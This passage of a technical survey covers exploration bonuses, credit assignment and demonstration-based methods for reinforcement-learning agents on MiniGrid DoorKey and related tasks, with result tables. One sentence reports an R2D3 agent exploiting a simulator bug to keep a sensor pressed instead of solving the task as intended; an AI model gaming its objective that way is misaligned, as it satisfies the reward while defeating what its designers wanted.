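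Noise causes the opposite problem, in which the bonus does not fade. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* shows that an agent can keep earning some prediction-based rewards from randomness it has already learned to model. Catacora Ocana and colleagues tested ICM in a maze of seven rooms, with three runs per condition. The agent learned to reach the reward in almost every episode when its actions were reliable. With sticky actions at a rate of 25%, it never reached the reward in 40 million environment steps and rarely left the first room. Standard DoorKey does not have this kind of noise.

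### Results on DoorKey and KeyCorridor

Kayal and colleagues provide the most detailed comparison on DoorKey. They trained PPO alone and with each of four bonuses: a count bonus, ICM, a reward for the entropy of the policy, and DIAYN. They used five seeds and 40 million frames per run. Before the task reward came in, DIAYN trained ten separate behaviours for 25 million frames, rewarding each for reaching states that distinguish it from the others. Agents received the usual 7×7 codes on the 16×16 grid and images on the 8×8 grid. The table gives the average number of frames agents took to reach the goal once and three times.

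| Method | 16×16, codes: first success | 16×16, codes: third success | 8×8, images: first success | 8×8, images: third success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO alone | 1,242,000 | 3,187,000 | 31,000 | 76,000 |
| count bonus | 496,000 | 783,000 | 93,000 | 144,000 |
| ICM | 1,089,000 | 1,684,000 | 445,000 | 714,000 |
| entropy bonus | 595,000 | 3,301,000 | 27,000 | 125,000 |
| DIAYN, after pre-training | 2,087,000 | 2,517,000 | never | never |

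On the 16×16 grid, the count bonus led to the highest return, followed by ICM. PPO alone struggled to solve the grid in 40 million frames, even though it first reached the goal after 1.2 million, the equivalent of fewer than 500 full-length episodes. The count bonus also helped after the first success. Agents with it needed about 290,000 more frames to succeed twice more, compared with 1.9 million for PPO alone and 2.7 million with the entropy bonus.

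The average times to first success are uncertain, because the standard deviation across the five runs with the count bonus was larger than the mean. The result also reversed with images, where agents with a count bonus took three times as long as plain PPO to first reach the goal. Kayal and colleagues attribute this to the hashing, which does not pick out the details that matter. They also reused the settings from the other version of the task, so better tuning might narrow the gap.

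Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, used more runs but fewer steps. PPO solved DoorKey 8×8 in 17 of 20 runs of 2 million steps with a small episodic bonus for new 7×7 views, and in 11 of 20 without the bonus. A two-sided exact test on those counts gives a p-value of about 0.08, so chance could explain the gap. When Metoyer moved the 20 agents trained with the bonus to 16×16 grids, 8 succeeded.

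How an algorithm delivers a bonus can matter as much as what it rewards. Metoyer also trained agents with a "need" for new views that grows over time and falls with each new view. Metoyer scaled this bonus so that a random agent would earn the same total from it as from the episodic bonus. Agents solved the 8×8 grid in 11 of 20 runs when the need grew slowly and in none when it grew four times as fast.

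In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026), the episodic bonus showed no clear advantage over PPO alone on DoorKey 8×8 after 1 million steps, with five seeds for each. On 16×16, the better of the two methods had an average success rate of 4.5% over 2 million steps. Kayal and colleagues got much better results on that grid, in runs 20 times as long.

Novelty bonuses do not always combine well with a stronger learner. Ferrao and Cunha (2025), in *World Model Agents with Change-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, tested one with DreamerV3, which learns a model of its environment and practises inside it. Their bonus was

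1 / (n(s) + n(c))

where n(s) is the number of visits to the state and n(c) is the number of times the agent has seen the latest change. The algorithm resets the counts at random moments to stop the bonus from fading.

Ferrao and Cunha trained agents for 3 million steps on Unlock, with five runs for each combination. The novelty bonus lowered DreamerV3's returns and made them more variable, but it helped IMPALA, an older algorithm without a world model, on the same task. It also modestly helped DreamerV3 in Crafter, a more complex survival game.

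In another test, agents trained on DoorKey for 1 million steps with only the novelty bonus, then moved to Unlock. DreamerV3 earned almost no reward for its first 200,000 steps on Unlock, but later overtook IMPALA. The test had only one run per algorithm, so it is weak evidence of how well such training carries over.

Ferrao and Cunha say the bonus size is delicate to tune, and suggest starting with a large bonus and reducing it during training. *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead adjusts the size automatically, and tests this method on DoorKey 8×8, KeyCorridorS3R3 and three other MiniGrid tasks with five seeds.

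### Does success on one hard task carry over to others?

Researchers disagree about how well a good result on one hard task predicts results on others. Taiga and colleagues (2020) argued that it predicts little, and Catacora Ocana and colleagues agree. According to Kayal and colleagues' summary, RND, ICM and pseudo-counts did no better than ε-greedy exploration in Taiga and colleagues' comparison on Atari games.

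Massari and colleagues found large differences even within MiniGrid. They compared A2C, a simpler relative of PPO, with two versions that added a bonus. One rewarded surprising observations, and the other rewarded *empowerment*, which is roughly how much the agent's actions influence what it sees next. The table gives the average number of frames an agent took to solve each task over ten runs, with failed runs counted as 10 million frames.

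| Task | A2C alone | Surprise bonus | Empowerment bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| three rooms, no keys | 6.7 million | 330,000 | 670,000 |
| DoorKey 8×8 | 2.8 million | 1.2 million | 2.7 million |
| KeyCorridorS3R1 | 250,000 | 280,000 | 210,000 |

The surprise bonus made learning 20 times as fast in the three rooms but did not help in KeyCorridor. On DoorKey, no difference was statistically significant across all ten runs. The surprise bonus outperformed the other two agents only after Massari and colleagues excluded a run in which both of those agents had failed. That is weak evidence, because a bonus is partly meant to make failure less frequent.

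But a bonus could add little in that version of KeyCorridor, which is easy enough that Metoyer's PPO solved it without one in all 20 runs. The same method can look useless on one task and essential on another, depending on how hard each task is for plain exploration.

There is also evidence that bonuses transfer. DoWhaM did well on all eight of its tasks, and the count bonus of Kayal and colleagues learned fastest on all four of theirs when agents received codes instead of images. Even there, the first method to reach the goal varied by task: the count bonus on DoorKey, ICM in an empty room, the entropy bonus in a room with two coloured doors, and DIAYN's pre-training in a grid of four rooms.

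*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* tests transfer more directly. Metoyer ran a computer search over rewards for seeing a new view, picking up an object, dropping one, and toggling a door or box. The search used only DoorKey 8×8 and UnlockPickup, and Metoyer then tested the chosen reward on KeyCorridorS3R2 with 20 new seeds. Agents trained with it had a higher average success rate than those trained with PPO alone or the episodic novelty bonus, but they solved the task in only 4 of the 20 runs, compared with 20 of 20 for a hand-designed reward tied to the key and the locked door.

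The positive results mostly come from tasks that share MiniGrid's rules. DoWhaM depends on the fact that "pickup" and "toggle" usually do nothing under those rules, which makes them stand out from other actions. In a game where every action always changes something, E(a) equals U(a) for every action and the bonus is always zero. Random noise also eliminates the bonus, because it makes every action appear to change something. The evidence therefore supports transfer between similar key-and-door grids much more strongly than transfer to other kinds of hard exploration.

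Researchers still use harder versions of the problem as tests. *Going Beyond State-Reaching* (2026) tests its agent on KeyCorridorS5R3 and *Montezuma's Revenge*, but the agent looks for reusable skills instead of relying on a bonus for each new state.

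## Why can learning fail after the first success?

An agent that has reached the goal once may still struggle to learn the task, as plain PPO did on the 16×16 grid in Kayal and colleagues' experiments. Exploration gets the agent to the goal, but the agent must then work out which earlier actions earned the reward, a separate problem called *credit assignment*. *Hindsight Credit Assignment* (2019) describes exploration as discovering useful data and credit assignment as making use of it.

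### How slowly value travels back

Suppose an agent with a table of Q-values has just walked the direct 18-step route through the 8×8 grid for the first time. One-step Q-learning updates each entry using only the immediate reward and the values of the next state. If the agent updates the 18 entries in the order it visited the states, only the last one changes, because every other step earns no reward and leads to a state whose values are still zero. A second pass through the episode raises the 17th entry, and the first action gains no value until the 18th pass.

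Each update usually moves an estimate only part of the way towards its target. A learning rate of 0.1 closes a tenth of the gap each time, so the first action's estimate takes nearly 180 passes to reach half its final value. Updating backwards from the goal is much faster. With a learning rate of 1, a single backward pass gives all 18 actions their full value. *Topological Experience Replay* also updates backwards, starting from the ends of episodes.

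DQN instead draws stored steps at random. If its memory holds 100,000 steps and each update uses 32 of them, a given step comes up about once in 3,100 updates. Value has to pass through the 18 steps in the right order, which takes about 56,000 updates on average, even if every update moves the estimate all the way to its target. DQN often makes one update per four environment steps, so this takes about 225,000 environment steps. By then, a full memory has replaced its contents twice, and the successful episode is gone. A larger memory doesn't help, because each step then comes up less often. In practice, the network applies what it learns to similar states, so DQN can learn faster than this calculation suggests.

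Discounting weakens the signal further. On the 18-step route, the first action receives 0.99^17, or about 0.84, of the final reward with a discount of 0.99, but only 0.17 with a discount of 0.9. A random agent's first success usually takes more steps. If it takes 400, the first action receives about 0.018 of the reward with a discount of 0.99 and 5 × 10^−19 with 0.9.

### How PPO can lose a success

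PPO credits many earlier actions at once, but it uses each batch of experience briefly and then discards it. Suppose one episode in 1,000 succeeds and the others run for the full 640 steps. With a common batch size of 2,048 steps, only about one batch in 300 contains a success. PPO also limits policy changes, which keeps it from learning much from that batch. With the usual limit of 20%, an action's probability can rise from 1/7, or 0.143, to only about 0.17.

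Later failures can undo this gain. If the prediction network has learned to predict some reward after the agent takes the key, an episode in which the agent doesn't reach the goal earns less than predicted. PPO then makes the actions in that episode less likely, including useful ones such as taking the key.

Standard policy-gradient methods also credit a reward to every action that came before it, as Mesnard, Weber and colleagues (2020) point out in *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. In a 400-step success, this includes all the wrong turns. Such errors average out over many successes, but not over one.

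### Replaying successes

An agent can get more out of a rare success by storing it and learning from it repeatedly. Oh, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *Self-Imitation Learning*, have the agent copy its own best decisions, so it needs no demonstrations from an expert. Their algorithm stores each state and action with the return R that followed, and adjusts the policy to reduce

−log π(action | state) × max(R − V(state), 0)

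where V(state) is the return that the agent currently predicts. If R is higher than the prediction, the action becomes more likely. Otherwise the term is zero and the agent ignores that step. The algorithm also draws steps with a probability proportional to the gap between R and V. In DoorKey, where every failure has a return of zero, nearly all draws would come from successes.

This rule is sound when actions have predictable results, because the best policy can obtain at least as high a return from a state as the agent has already obtained there. When results are random, a high return may be due to luck.

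Oh and colleagues added self-imitation to A2C and tested it on a small grid with a key, a door and a treasure. For a long time, plain A2C opened the door but didn't go on to the treasure. A count bonus made learning faster, and self-imitation made it faster still. They then put two apples worth 1 point each near the start and gave the agent 50 steps. Many agents learned to collect only the apples, and only the agent with both self-imitation and the count bonus consistently learned to collect everything. The bonus made the treasure easier to find, and self-imitation made the agent more likely to return to it.

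In *Montezuma's Revenge*, plain A2C often took the key in its best episodes but did not learn to do so consistently. With self-imitation, it scored 2,500, while three agents with count-based bonuses scored 75 to 273. It scored only 1,100 on the same game in a broader test of 49 games, which used slightly different settings. In *Venture*, the agent never received a reward, so it had nothing to imitate and scored zero.

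Whether replaying good episodes helped depended on the update rule. Oh and colleagues also replayed the same high-return steps with a standard correction that gives less weight to actions the current policy has become less likely to take. With this correction, the median score across the 49 games was 47% of human level, compared with 96% for plain A2C and 139% for self-imitation. They suggest that the correction keeps the agent from learning much from old successes once its policy has changed.

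### Ranking whole episodes

Self-imitation needs a reward before it has anything worth copying. RAPID, which Zha, Ma and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Rank the Episodes*, also copies episodes that explored well. It gives each episode the score

w₀ × task reward + w₁ × (distinct states / total states) + w₂ × average of 1/√N(s)

where N(s) is the same visit count as in the count bonus and the three weights are constants. An agent that spins in place for 640 steps sees four states, so the second part of its score is 4/640, or about 0.006, before weighting. An agent that never repeats a state gets 1. The algorithm keeps the 10,000 state–action pairs from the highest-scoring episodes and trains the policy to copy them, alongside the usual PPO updates.

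The table shows results on three KeyCorridor grids, with five runs each. The figures are averages of the highest return each run reached during training, so they may overstate how well the final policies performed.

| Version | S3R2 | S3R3 | S4R3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| full RAPID | 0.934 | 0.922 | 0.473 |
| no task reward in the score | 0.929 | 0.903 | 0.035 |
| no share of distinct states in the score | 0.933 | 0.885 | 0.150 |
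| no visit counts in the score | 0.934 | 0.912 | 0.244 |
| episodes stored without ranking | 0.527 | 0.013 | 0.001 |
| score used as a reward, nothing stored | 0.018 | 0.012 | 0.000 |

In the last row, the agent receives the same score as a reward at the end of each episode, but it almost never succeeds because it learns from each episode only once. On the two smaller grids, ranking episodes by exploration alone works nearly as well as the full method. On the largest grid, the agent also has to recognise and repeat the episodes that earned a reward.

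RAPID outperformed self-imitation learning on every MiniGrid task that Zha and colleagues tried, and it was the only method in their comparison to reach the goal in KeyCorridorS4R3 within 20 million steps. But too much imitation can hurt either method. More imitation updates made RAPID learn faster at first but sometimes led to a worse final policy, and self-imitation learning got stuck on poor strategies in a few Atari games.

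### When the key pays off much later

In DoorKey, the agent receives no other reward between taking the key and reaching the goal. Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018), in *Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value*, designed a three-dimensional task, Key-to-Door, in which other rewards hide the benefit of the key. Each episode has three phases:

1. The agent spends 5 seconds in two small connected rooms. It can take a key by touching it, but this earns nothing.
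2. It spends 30 seconds in another room collecting apples worth 5 points each. There are about 36 of them.
3. It faces a locked door in a short corridor. If it took the key, it can walk through the door to a goal worth 10 points.

The agent can easily touch the key by accident, so the main difficulty is learning that the key mattered. The agent acts 15 times per second, so the 30-second apple phase lasts 450 steps. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, the 10 points at the goal are worth only about 0.1 at the start of that phase.

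Removing the discount creates a different problem, because the number of apples varies between episodes. Each of 120 tiles has a 0.3 chance of holding an apple. For an agent that collects them all, the total apple reward has a variance of 120 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 5² = 630, or a standard deviation of about 25 points. Detecting the key's 10-point benefit at two standard errors would take about 50 episodes with the key and 50 without it.

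Hung and colleagues derive a more general formula for how clearly the returns show the effect of early actions:

signal-to-noise ratio ≈ signal² / (apple variance × C + other variance)

where the signal is the size of the average policy update for the first phase and C does not depend on the rewards. Their experiments agree with it. Without discounting, an agent with an ordinary recurrent network learned the task when the apple rewards varied little, and did worse as the variance increased.

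Their remedy, *temporal value transport*, uses an agent that stores its experiences in a memory and learns which ones to retrieve. At the door, the agent has to predict its coming reward, which depends on whether it took the key, so it learns to retrieve memories of the first phase. When a retrieval is strong enough, the algorithm changes the reward at each remembered moment t to

reward at t + α × w(t) × predicted value at the door

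where w(t) is the weight of that moment in the retrieval and α is a constant, such as 0.9. The agent then learns as if taking the key had paid off immediately, and the apples no longer obscure the effect.

With this method, the agent learned to take the key reliably, while the other agents in the comparison did not. The agent still has to open the door by chance a few times before it can learn which memories matter. If it retrieves irrelevant memories, it credits the wrong actions. On tasks that did not need long-term credit, the agent generally did as well with the method as without it, but did slightly worse on one.

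### Separating skill from luck

*Hindsight Credit Assignment* proposes using a known outcome to estimate how relevant an earlier action was. One way is to divide the action's probability given the outcome by its probability under the policy. If an agent takes the key in half of all episodes but in every successful one, the ratio is 2, so taking the key deserves credit. If it turns left first in half of all episodes and half of the successful ones, the ratio is 1, so the turn deserves none.

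Mesnard and colleagues reduce the noise by improving the prediction that the algorithm subtracts from the return. The prediction can use information from later in the episode, such as how many apples appeared, as long as that information does not reveal which action the agent took. The door opening would not qualify, because it shows that the agent took the key. Mesnard and colleagues prove that the difference between return and prediction then varies no more than it would with an ordinary prediction, and it usually varies less.

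In *Look Back*, Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026) train a model to predict how a recorded episode would have changed if the agent had acted differently while all chance events stayed the same. In Key-to-Door, the recorded and predicted episodes would contain the same apples, so the difference in return would come from the goal alone. Kim and colleagues find that such a model is easier to learn than an ordinary model of the environment when chance events are harder to predict than the effects of actions.

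Standard DoorKey has less of the noise that these methods remove, because only the goal gives a reward. Returns still vary with the layout and with the agent's random actions later in the episode.

### DoorKey results vary widely between runs

*Self-Confirming Superposition Traps in Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) studies another way learning can stall. A network with limited capacity may give two features overlapping representations if they rarely occur together under the current policy. When the agent tries something new and both features appear, the network confuses them, so the new behaviour receives less reward than it could.

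Shi and colleagues proved that this can happen in simple models, then tested whether more capacity helps on DoorKey. Their PPO agents saw the whole grid and trained for about 2.1 million steps on the 8×8 version. The researchers varied the *rank*, the number of independent signals that can pass from the layers that process the grid to those that choose actions. They trained each network with and without an entropy bonus, with three runs per setting. The table gives the percentage of 200 test episodes in which the final policy reached the goal.

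| Rank | No entropy bonus, mean | With entropy bonus, each run | With entropy bonus, mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0 | 0.0, 3.0, 0.5 | 1.2 |
| 16 | 0.3 | 39.0, 26.0, 12.0 | 25.7 |
| 64 | 0.0 | 16.5, 0.0, 27.5 | 14.7 |
| 128 | 0.5 | 23.5, 6.0, 3.5 | 11.0 |

The entropy bonus raised the average at every rank, but more capacity did not consistently help. Results varied so much between runs that the order of the three larger ranks is uncertain. Without the bonus on the 5×5 grid, all three rank-16 runs reached 100%, while the rank-128 runs reached 99.5%, 100% and 49.5%. Shi and colleagues do not present the DoorKey results as evidence of the confusion their theory describes.

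Without the bonus, rank-16 agents took the key in 32.3% of episodes but opened the door in only 2.0%. With the bonus, these figures rose to 72.2% and 35.2%. The bonus probably helped by keeping the policy from narrowing too early. The experiment does not show whether the bonus led to more early successes or helped the agents learn from the ones they had.

A follow-up experiment suggests that agents can also lose useful features as they continue to train. Shi and colleagues took the six agents with rank 16 or 128 that had trained with the bonus, and trained two copies of each for another 262,144 steps from the normal starting positions, freezing the layers that process the grid in one copy. The copy with frozen layers did better in all six pairs, with average success rates of 35.3% against 22.5% at rank 16 and 20.2% against 12.5% at rank 128. This may be because the unfrozen layers kept adapting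 to recent episodes, most of which were failures. But freezing the layers also changes how PPO scales its updates to the rest of the network, so the cause is uncertain.

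## How do demonstrations and easier starts help?

A *demonstration* is a recorded run of the task by a person, a program or a trained agent. It gives the learning agent a success to learn from before it has reached the goal itself. The agent can copy the demonstration, replay it alongside its own experience, or start episodes partway along the recorded route. If a policy for the opening moves already exists, it can also play them for the agent. Without any of these, the agent can still practise on easier versions of the task.

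### Copying the demonstrator

*Behaviour cloning* treats the task as ordinary prediction. The algorithm goes through the states in the demonstrations and adjusts the policy to reduce

−log π(demonstrated action | state)

which makes the demonstrator's action more likely in each state. This is the self-imitation formula without the comparison of returns. The algorithm doesn't use the reward at all, so it makes no difference that the reward is sparse.

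The copied policy is reliable only in states that resemble the demonstrations. Schraner explains that a slight departure from the recorded routes can lead to situations the demonstrations don't cover. This can easily happen in DoorKey. A good demonstrator toggles the locked door once, which unlocks and opens it, and walks through. The demonstrations therefore never show a door that is unlocked but closed. An agent that toggles twice by mistake closes the door again and has no example to follow.

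Small error rates matter more in long tasks. If the agent makes an unrecoverable mistake on 1% of steps, it completes an 18-step route 83% of the time but a 100-step route only 37% of the time. One remedy, which Schraner credits to Ross and colleagues (2011), is to let the agent act, record the unfamiliar situations it reaches, and have a person label them with the right actions.

### How many demonstrations copying takes

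*BabyAI* introduced 19 tasks in which an agent follows written instructions in MiniGrid. A hand-written program supplies the demonstrations, planning shortest paths only through parts of the grid it has already seen. The layouts vary, and a task counts as solved when the agent succeeds in at least 99% of episodes.

*BabyAI 1.1* (Hui, Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues, 2020) improved the agent's network and the way it represents each tile. The table compares how many demonstrations copying needed in the two studies with how many episodes PPO needed in the original study. For 2020, it gives the smallest number of demonstrations that met the 99% standard, out of the few numbers that Hui and colleagues tried.

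| Task | Copying, 2018 | PPO, 2018 | Copying, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| go to the red ball, among grey boxes | 8,400–12,400 | 15,900–17,400 | 5,000 |
| go to the red ball, among mixed objects | 50,000–62,000 | 261,000–334,000 | 5,000 |
| go to a named object | 149,000–193,000 | 903,000–1.1 million | 50,000 |
| pick up an object described by its location | 204,000–241,000 | 1.4–1.6 million | 500,000 |
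| put one object next to another | 245,000–323,000 | 2.2–2.7 million | 100,000 |
| go to a named object in a maze of nine rooms | 341,000–409,000 | 816,000–2.0 million | 100,000 |

The apparent setback on the fourth task arises because the 2020 test increased the number of demonstrations in large steps. Agents reached 98.6% with 100,000 demonstrations, and the next number tried was 500,000. On the second task, the better network reduced the demonstrations needed about tenfold, so the older counts reflect the network as much as the task. Even 5,000 demonstrations is far more than a person would want to record for a task as simple as walking up to a ball.

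None of these six tasks involves a locked door, but two harder ones do, and for those the agents copied a million demonstrations. In Unlock, a BabyAI task that is larger than the MiniGrid task of the same name, the instruction tells the agent which door to open. Success rose from 98.4% in 2018 to 100% in 2020. In GoToImpUnlock, the agent must reach an object in a locked room, but the instruction doesn't mention the lock. Success on this task was 87.2% in 2018 and 84.0% in 2020. Each figure comes from 512 test episodes, and the 2020 figure comes from a single training run, so the drop may be chance. The demonstrations for GoToImpUnlock average 110 steps, so a success rate of 84% corresponds to about one fatal mistake in every 630 steps.

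Models trained to copy demonstrations may still misidentify the required action. *Improving Long-Horizon Imitation Through Instruction Prediction* (2023) lists instructions that models generated for new levels of BossLevel, the hardest BabyAI task, after training on 12,500, 50,000 or 100,000 demonstrations. In one example, the correct instruction was to pick up the grey key, but all three models produced "open up the grey key". A few examples can't show how common such errors are.

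The choice of demonstrations matters as well as their number. In *BabyAI*, copying a trained PPO agent took only 1,500 to 2,100 demonstrations on the easiest task, about a fifth of what copying the hand-written program took. The PPO agent had the same kind of network as the learner, which may have made its behaviour easier to reproduce. Choosing demonstrations based on the learner's failures helped about as much. Training began with 1,024 demonstrations, and each round added new ones for episodes the agent had failed. This reduced the total to between 1,700 and 1,900 on the easiest task and cut it by a third to a half on the next two.

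### Replaying demonstrations alongside experience

*Making Efficient Use of Demonstrations to Solve Hard Exploration Problems* (Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues, 2019) introduced R2D3, an agent that needed only 100 demonstrations per task because it also learned from its own attempts. R2D3 is a relative of DQN with a network that can remember earlier observations. It stores the demonstrations separately from its own experience, and draws each item in a training batch from the demonstrations with probability ρ and from its own experience otherwise.

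R2D3's demonstrations stay available throughout training, unlike a rare success in DQN's memory. R2D3's targets also include the rewards from five steps instead of one, so value can move back along an 18-step route in as few as four successive updates.

Gulcehre and colleagues tested R2D3 on eight tasks in a three-dimensional world where the colours, shapes and positions of objects change every episode. In Wall Sensor, the task most like DoorKey, the agent picks up an object and touches it to a sensor on the wall. This opens a door to a room with an apple, which gives the only reward.

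R2D3 learned six of the eight tasks and matched or beat the human demonstrators on four. Behaviour cloning learned none of the tasks from the same demonstrations, and neither did DQfD, an earlier method that replays demonstrations but has no memory of past observations. Each agent that practised did so for at least 10 billion steps, but R2D3 without demonstrations never earned a positive reward. The two tasks R2D3 did not learn depend most on memory.

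R2D3 worked best when ρ, the share of demonstrations in its training data, was very small but not zero. Gulcehre and colleagues trained 120 agents with four values of ρ, and the lower values consistently did better. They suggest that an agent trained too much on demonstrations may overfit to those runs and do worse on new layouts.

The researchers also examined what the agents did before earning any reward. In the Baseball task, the agent must pick up a bat, knock a ball off a tall stand, pick up the ball and touch it to a sensor to open a door. They recorded how often agents reached each milestone, none of which earned a reward.

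After 500 million steps, none of the ten agents earned a reward in 200 test episodes, but the five R2D3 agents were already picking up and raising the bat. The five agents without demonstrations rarely touched it, and did so even less as training went on. By 4 billion steps, three of the R2D3 agents succeeded in almost every episode, while the other two were still struggling to hit the ball off the stand.

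A likely reason is that the demonstrations contain the final reward. The network can learn from them that holding the bat has value, and the agent then explores with the bat in hand. In DoorKey, an equivalent agent would take the key and wander near the door long before it first reached the goal. Such an agent still has to practise. On another task, Push Blocks, R2D3 pushed the blocks much more than the agent without demonstrations, but it began to learn from its own rewards only after about 20 billion steps.

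Because R2D3 learns from reward as well as demonstrations, it can find solutions that the demonstrators did not intend. In one task, people stacked two objects so that one kept pressing a sensor. R2D3 instead exploited a bug by pressing an object against the sensor in a way that left the sensor on.

### Starting next to the goal

A demonstration also supplies a list of states on the way to the goal, and a program that can restore saved states can start episodes from any of them. The *backward method* starts episodes at the end of the list. Once the agent succeeds from there, the program moves the starting point earlier, and it repeats this until the agent starts from the normal position.

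A random agent has a 1 in 10,368 chance of completing the eight-step solution to the 5×5 DoorKey grid without a mistake, if actions that do nothing don't count as mistakes. To show how much starting closer to the goal helps, the table splits the route into four stages. It assumes that the agent has fully learned each stage before it moves to an earlier start.

| Where the episode starts | New actions to find | Chance per attempt | Average attempts |
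|---|---|---|---|
| beside the goal, facing it | forward | 1/3 | 3 |
| in front of the unlocked, open door | forward, forward, right | 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/32 | 32 |
| with the key in hand | left, toggle | 1/4 × 1/3 = 1/12 | 12 |
| the normal start | forward, pickup | 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9 | 9 |

The four searches take 56 attempts on average, compared with 10,368 for a single search from the normal start. The chance of completing each stage is the same in both cases, but the average numbers of attempts add instead of multiplying. Moving the start back by one action at a time would reduce the total to 26. A real learner needs more than one success per stage, because each PPO update changes the policy only slightly, but it succeeds often enough to learn.

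Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, tested the method on a combination lock with two actions. On a lock of N steps, the agent learns one new action at each of N starting points and plays at most N steps per attempt, so its learning time grows with N² instead of exponentially. For N = 20, that is at most about 420 steps on average, while acting at random takes about a million attempts. Their experiments with a policy-gradient learner showed the same contrast between quadratic and exponential growth.

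They then applied the method to *Montezuma's Revenge*, where random actions earn a reward only about once in half a million steps. The agent first started in front of the key in the opening room, then halfway up the ladder to it, then before the jump over the skull. The program moved the start earlier whenever at least 20% of attempts scored as well as the demonstration had from that point.

The single demonstration scored 71,500 points. Salimans and Chen had recorded it with a tool that let them rewind the game and correct mistakes. The trained agent scored 74,500, the highest published result at the time. It beat the demonstration partly by collecting more diamonds and using a key that reappeared after a few minutes. Training took about 50 billion frames and two weeks on 128 graphics processors, so they didn't have the resources to repeat it and measure how reliable the method was.

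That score also depended on the game being predictable. With sticky actions at a rate of 25%, the average fell to 10,000. The method worked much less well on two other Atari games, *Gravitar* and *Pitfall*. An agent rarely reproduces the demonstrated states exactly, so it has to treat similar states alike, and Salimans and Chen suspect that this is harder to do from those games' images.

Starting from several routes can make the policy more robust. Ecoffet and colleagues used a version of the backward method to train networks on routes Go-Explore had found. For *Montezuma's Revenge*, they supplied ten routes, and the program picked one at random for each attempt and kept a separate starting point for each route. They did not establish whether this would be enough for their longest routes in *Pitfall*.

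In DoorKey, changes in layout are a bigger problem than noise. A recorded route fits only one arrangement of the wall, key and door, so an agent that practises on it may learn nothing about the others. A programmer can avoid this by generating a new layout each time and placing the agent directly in front of the goal or the open door. This requires no demonstration, but the programmer has to know which intermediate states matter.

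Random actions can't easily replace that knowledge. Salimans and Chen describe a robotics method by Florensa and colleagues (2017) that finds new starting states by taking random actions from existing ones and keeping those of suitable difficulty. No action in DoorKey relocks a door, so if such a search began beside the goal, it would never produce a start with a locked door, and the agent could practise walking to the goal without ever needing the key.

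### Letting a guide play the opening

*Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning* (Uchendu, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) gets a similar effect without restoring states. An existing policy, the *guide*, plays the first h steps of each episode, and the learner plays the rest. At first the guide takes the agent most of the way to the goal, and h shrinks to zero as the learner improves. The guide can be a copied policy, a hand-written program or an agent trained on another task. A physical robot can use this method because every episode begins from the normal start.

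Uchendu and colleagues tried the seemingly simpler approach of loading the guide's policy into the learner and continuing training, using an algorithm that also needs a network to predict returns. The policy started well and then got worse, because updates based on the untrained network's poor predictions erased what the policy had learned.

Their theorem covers a simplified version of the method for episodes of H steps. It has two main assumptions:

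1. The guide visits the states that matter. In every state and at every step, the probability that the best policy is there is at most C times the probability that the guide is there.
2. The learner can handle one decision at a time. If it chooses a single action n times, for rewards of up to R, its average shortfall from the best choice is at most f(n, R).

The algorithm works backwards from the last step. At each stage, the guide brings the agent to step h, the learner tries actions there, and the policy it has already learned plays the remaining steps. With T episodes divided equally among the stages, the final policy satisfies

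best return − learned return ≤ C × Σ f(T/H, H − h)

where the sum runs over all H steps. (Uchendu and colleagues define f as the total shortfall, but their later formulas follow only if it is the average.) For an ε-greedy learner with a table of S states and A actions, the right-hand side is of order

C × H^(7/3) × S^(1/3) × A^(1/3) / T^(1/3)

The learner therefore needs on the order of C³H⁷SA/δ³ episodes to bring the gap below δ. This number is polynomial in H as long as C is too.

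Suppose the guide in the 20-step lock with two actions takes the right action 95% of the time. It reaches the last state in 0.95^19, or 38%, of episodes, so C is about 2.65. At each stage, the guide gets the agent into position at least once every 2.65 episodes on average, and the learner then has an even chance of trying the right action. The 20 stages therefore take at most 20 × 2 × 2.65 = 106 episodes on average, compared with about a million for random action.

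The guarantee depends on how good the guide is. A guide that acts at random reaches the last state with probability 2^−19, so C is about 524,000 and again grows exponentially with the length of the lock. The first assumption requires only that the guide visit good states, even if it chooses some bad actions. In DoorKey, the guide can take useless actions and still get to the door, but on a lock it must choose good actions to reach good states.

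Taken literally, however, the assumption also requires the guide to reach states at the same step as the best policy. If faster solutions earn more, a guide that wastes its first step in every episode fails this requirement, although it would still be useful in practice. The bound is also very loose. For the 20-step lock and a gap of 0.1, it is roughly 10^14 episodes even with its unknown constant set to 1, far more than random action needs. The theorem is more useful for understanding how the number of episodes grows with H than for estimating how many a particular task needs.

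The experiments are better evidence of practical value. In one, a simulated robot arm had to lift a particular object and received a reward only if it succeeded. The table gives success rates after training with different numbers of demonstrations. The Q-learning agent without a guide also had the demonstrations in its memory.

| Demonstrations | Copying | Q-learning | Q-learning with a guide |
|---|---|---|---|
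| 20 | 5% | 29% | 54% |
| 200 | 16% | 44% | 52% |
| 2,000 | 30% | 15% | 52% |
| 20,000 | 48% | 27% | 55% |

The guide was a policy trained to copy demonstrations. Even a guide that succeeded only 5% of the time could get the learner to useful states. With 20,000 demonstrations, copying alone did nearly as well as learning with the guide.

On other tasks, a guide helped less. In large simulated mazes, no method scored above 0.1 out of 100 when it had only 10,000 recorded steps to start from. With the full dataset, adding a guide to a strong existing method lowered its average score from 50 to 29 on a task where a simulated hand opens a door. Uchendu and colleagues warn that a guide can make learning slower than it would be with random exploration. For example, a guide that stands still in a maze wastes the learner's time until the guide's turn ends.

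A variant that chose h at random in every episode learned more slowly at first but finished about as well on the robot-arm tasks. This suggests that the main benefit comes from visiting useful states, whatever the order. Salimans and Chen found the opposite in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where moving the start back gradually was essential. Their demonstration lasted about 15 minutes, so most random starting points would have left the agent with a long stretch of the game it hadn't learned yet.

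### From small grids to large ones

A guide trained on an easier task can also help. On the robot-arm task, Uchendu and colleagues used a guide that could lift objects but picked the right one only 5% of the time, and the learner still did much better than without a guide. A *curriculum* applies the same idea to training as a whole. The agent practises on easier tasks first and carries its policy over to harder ones.

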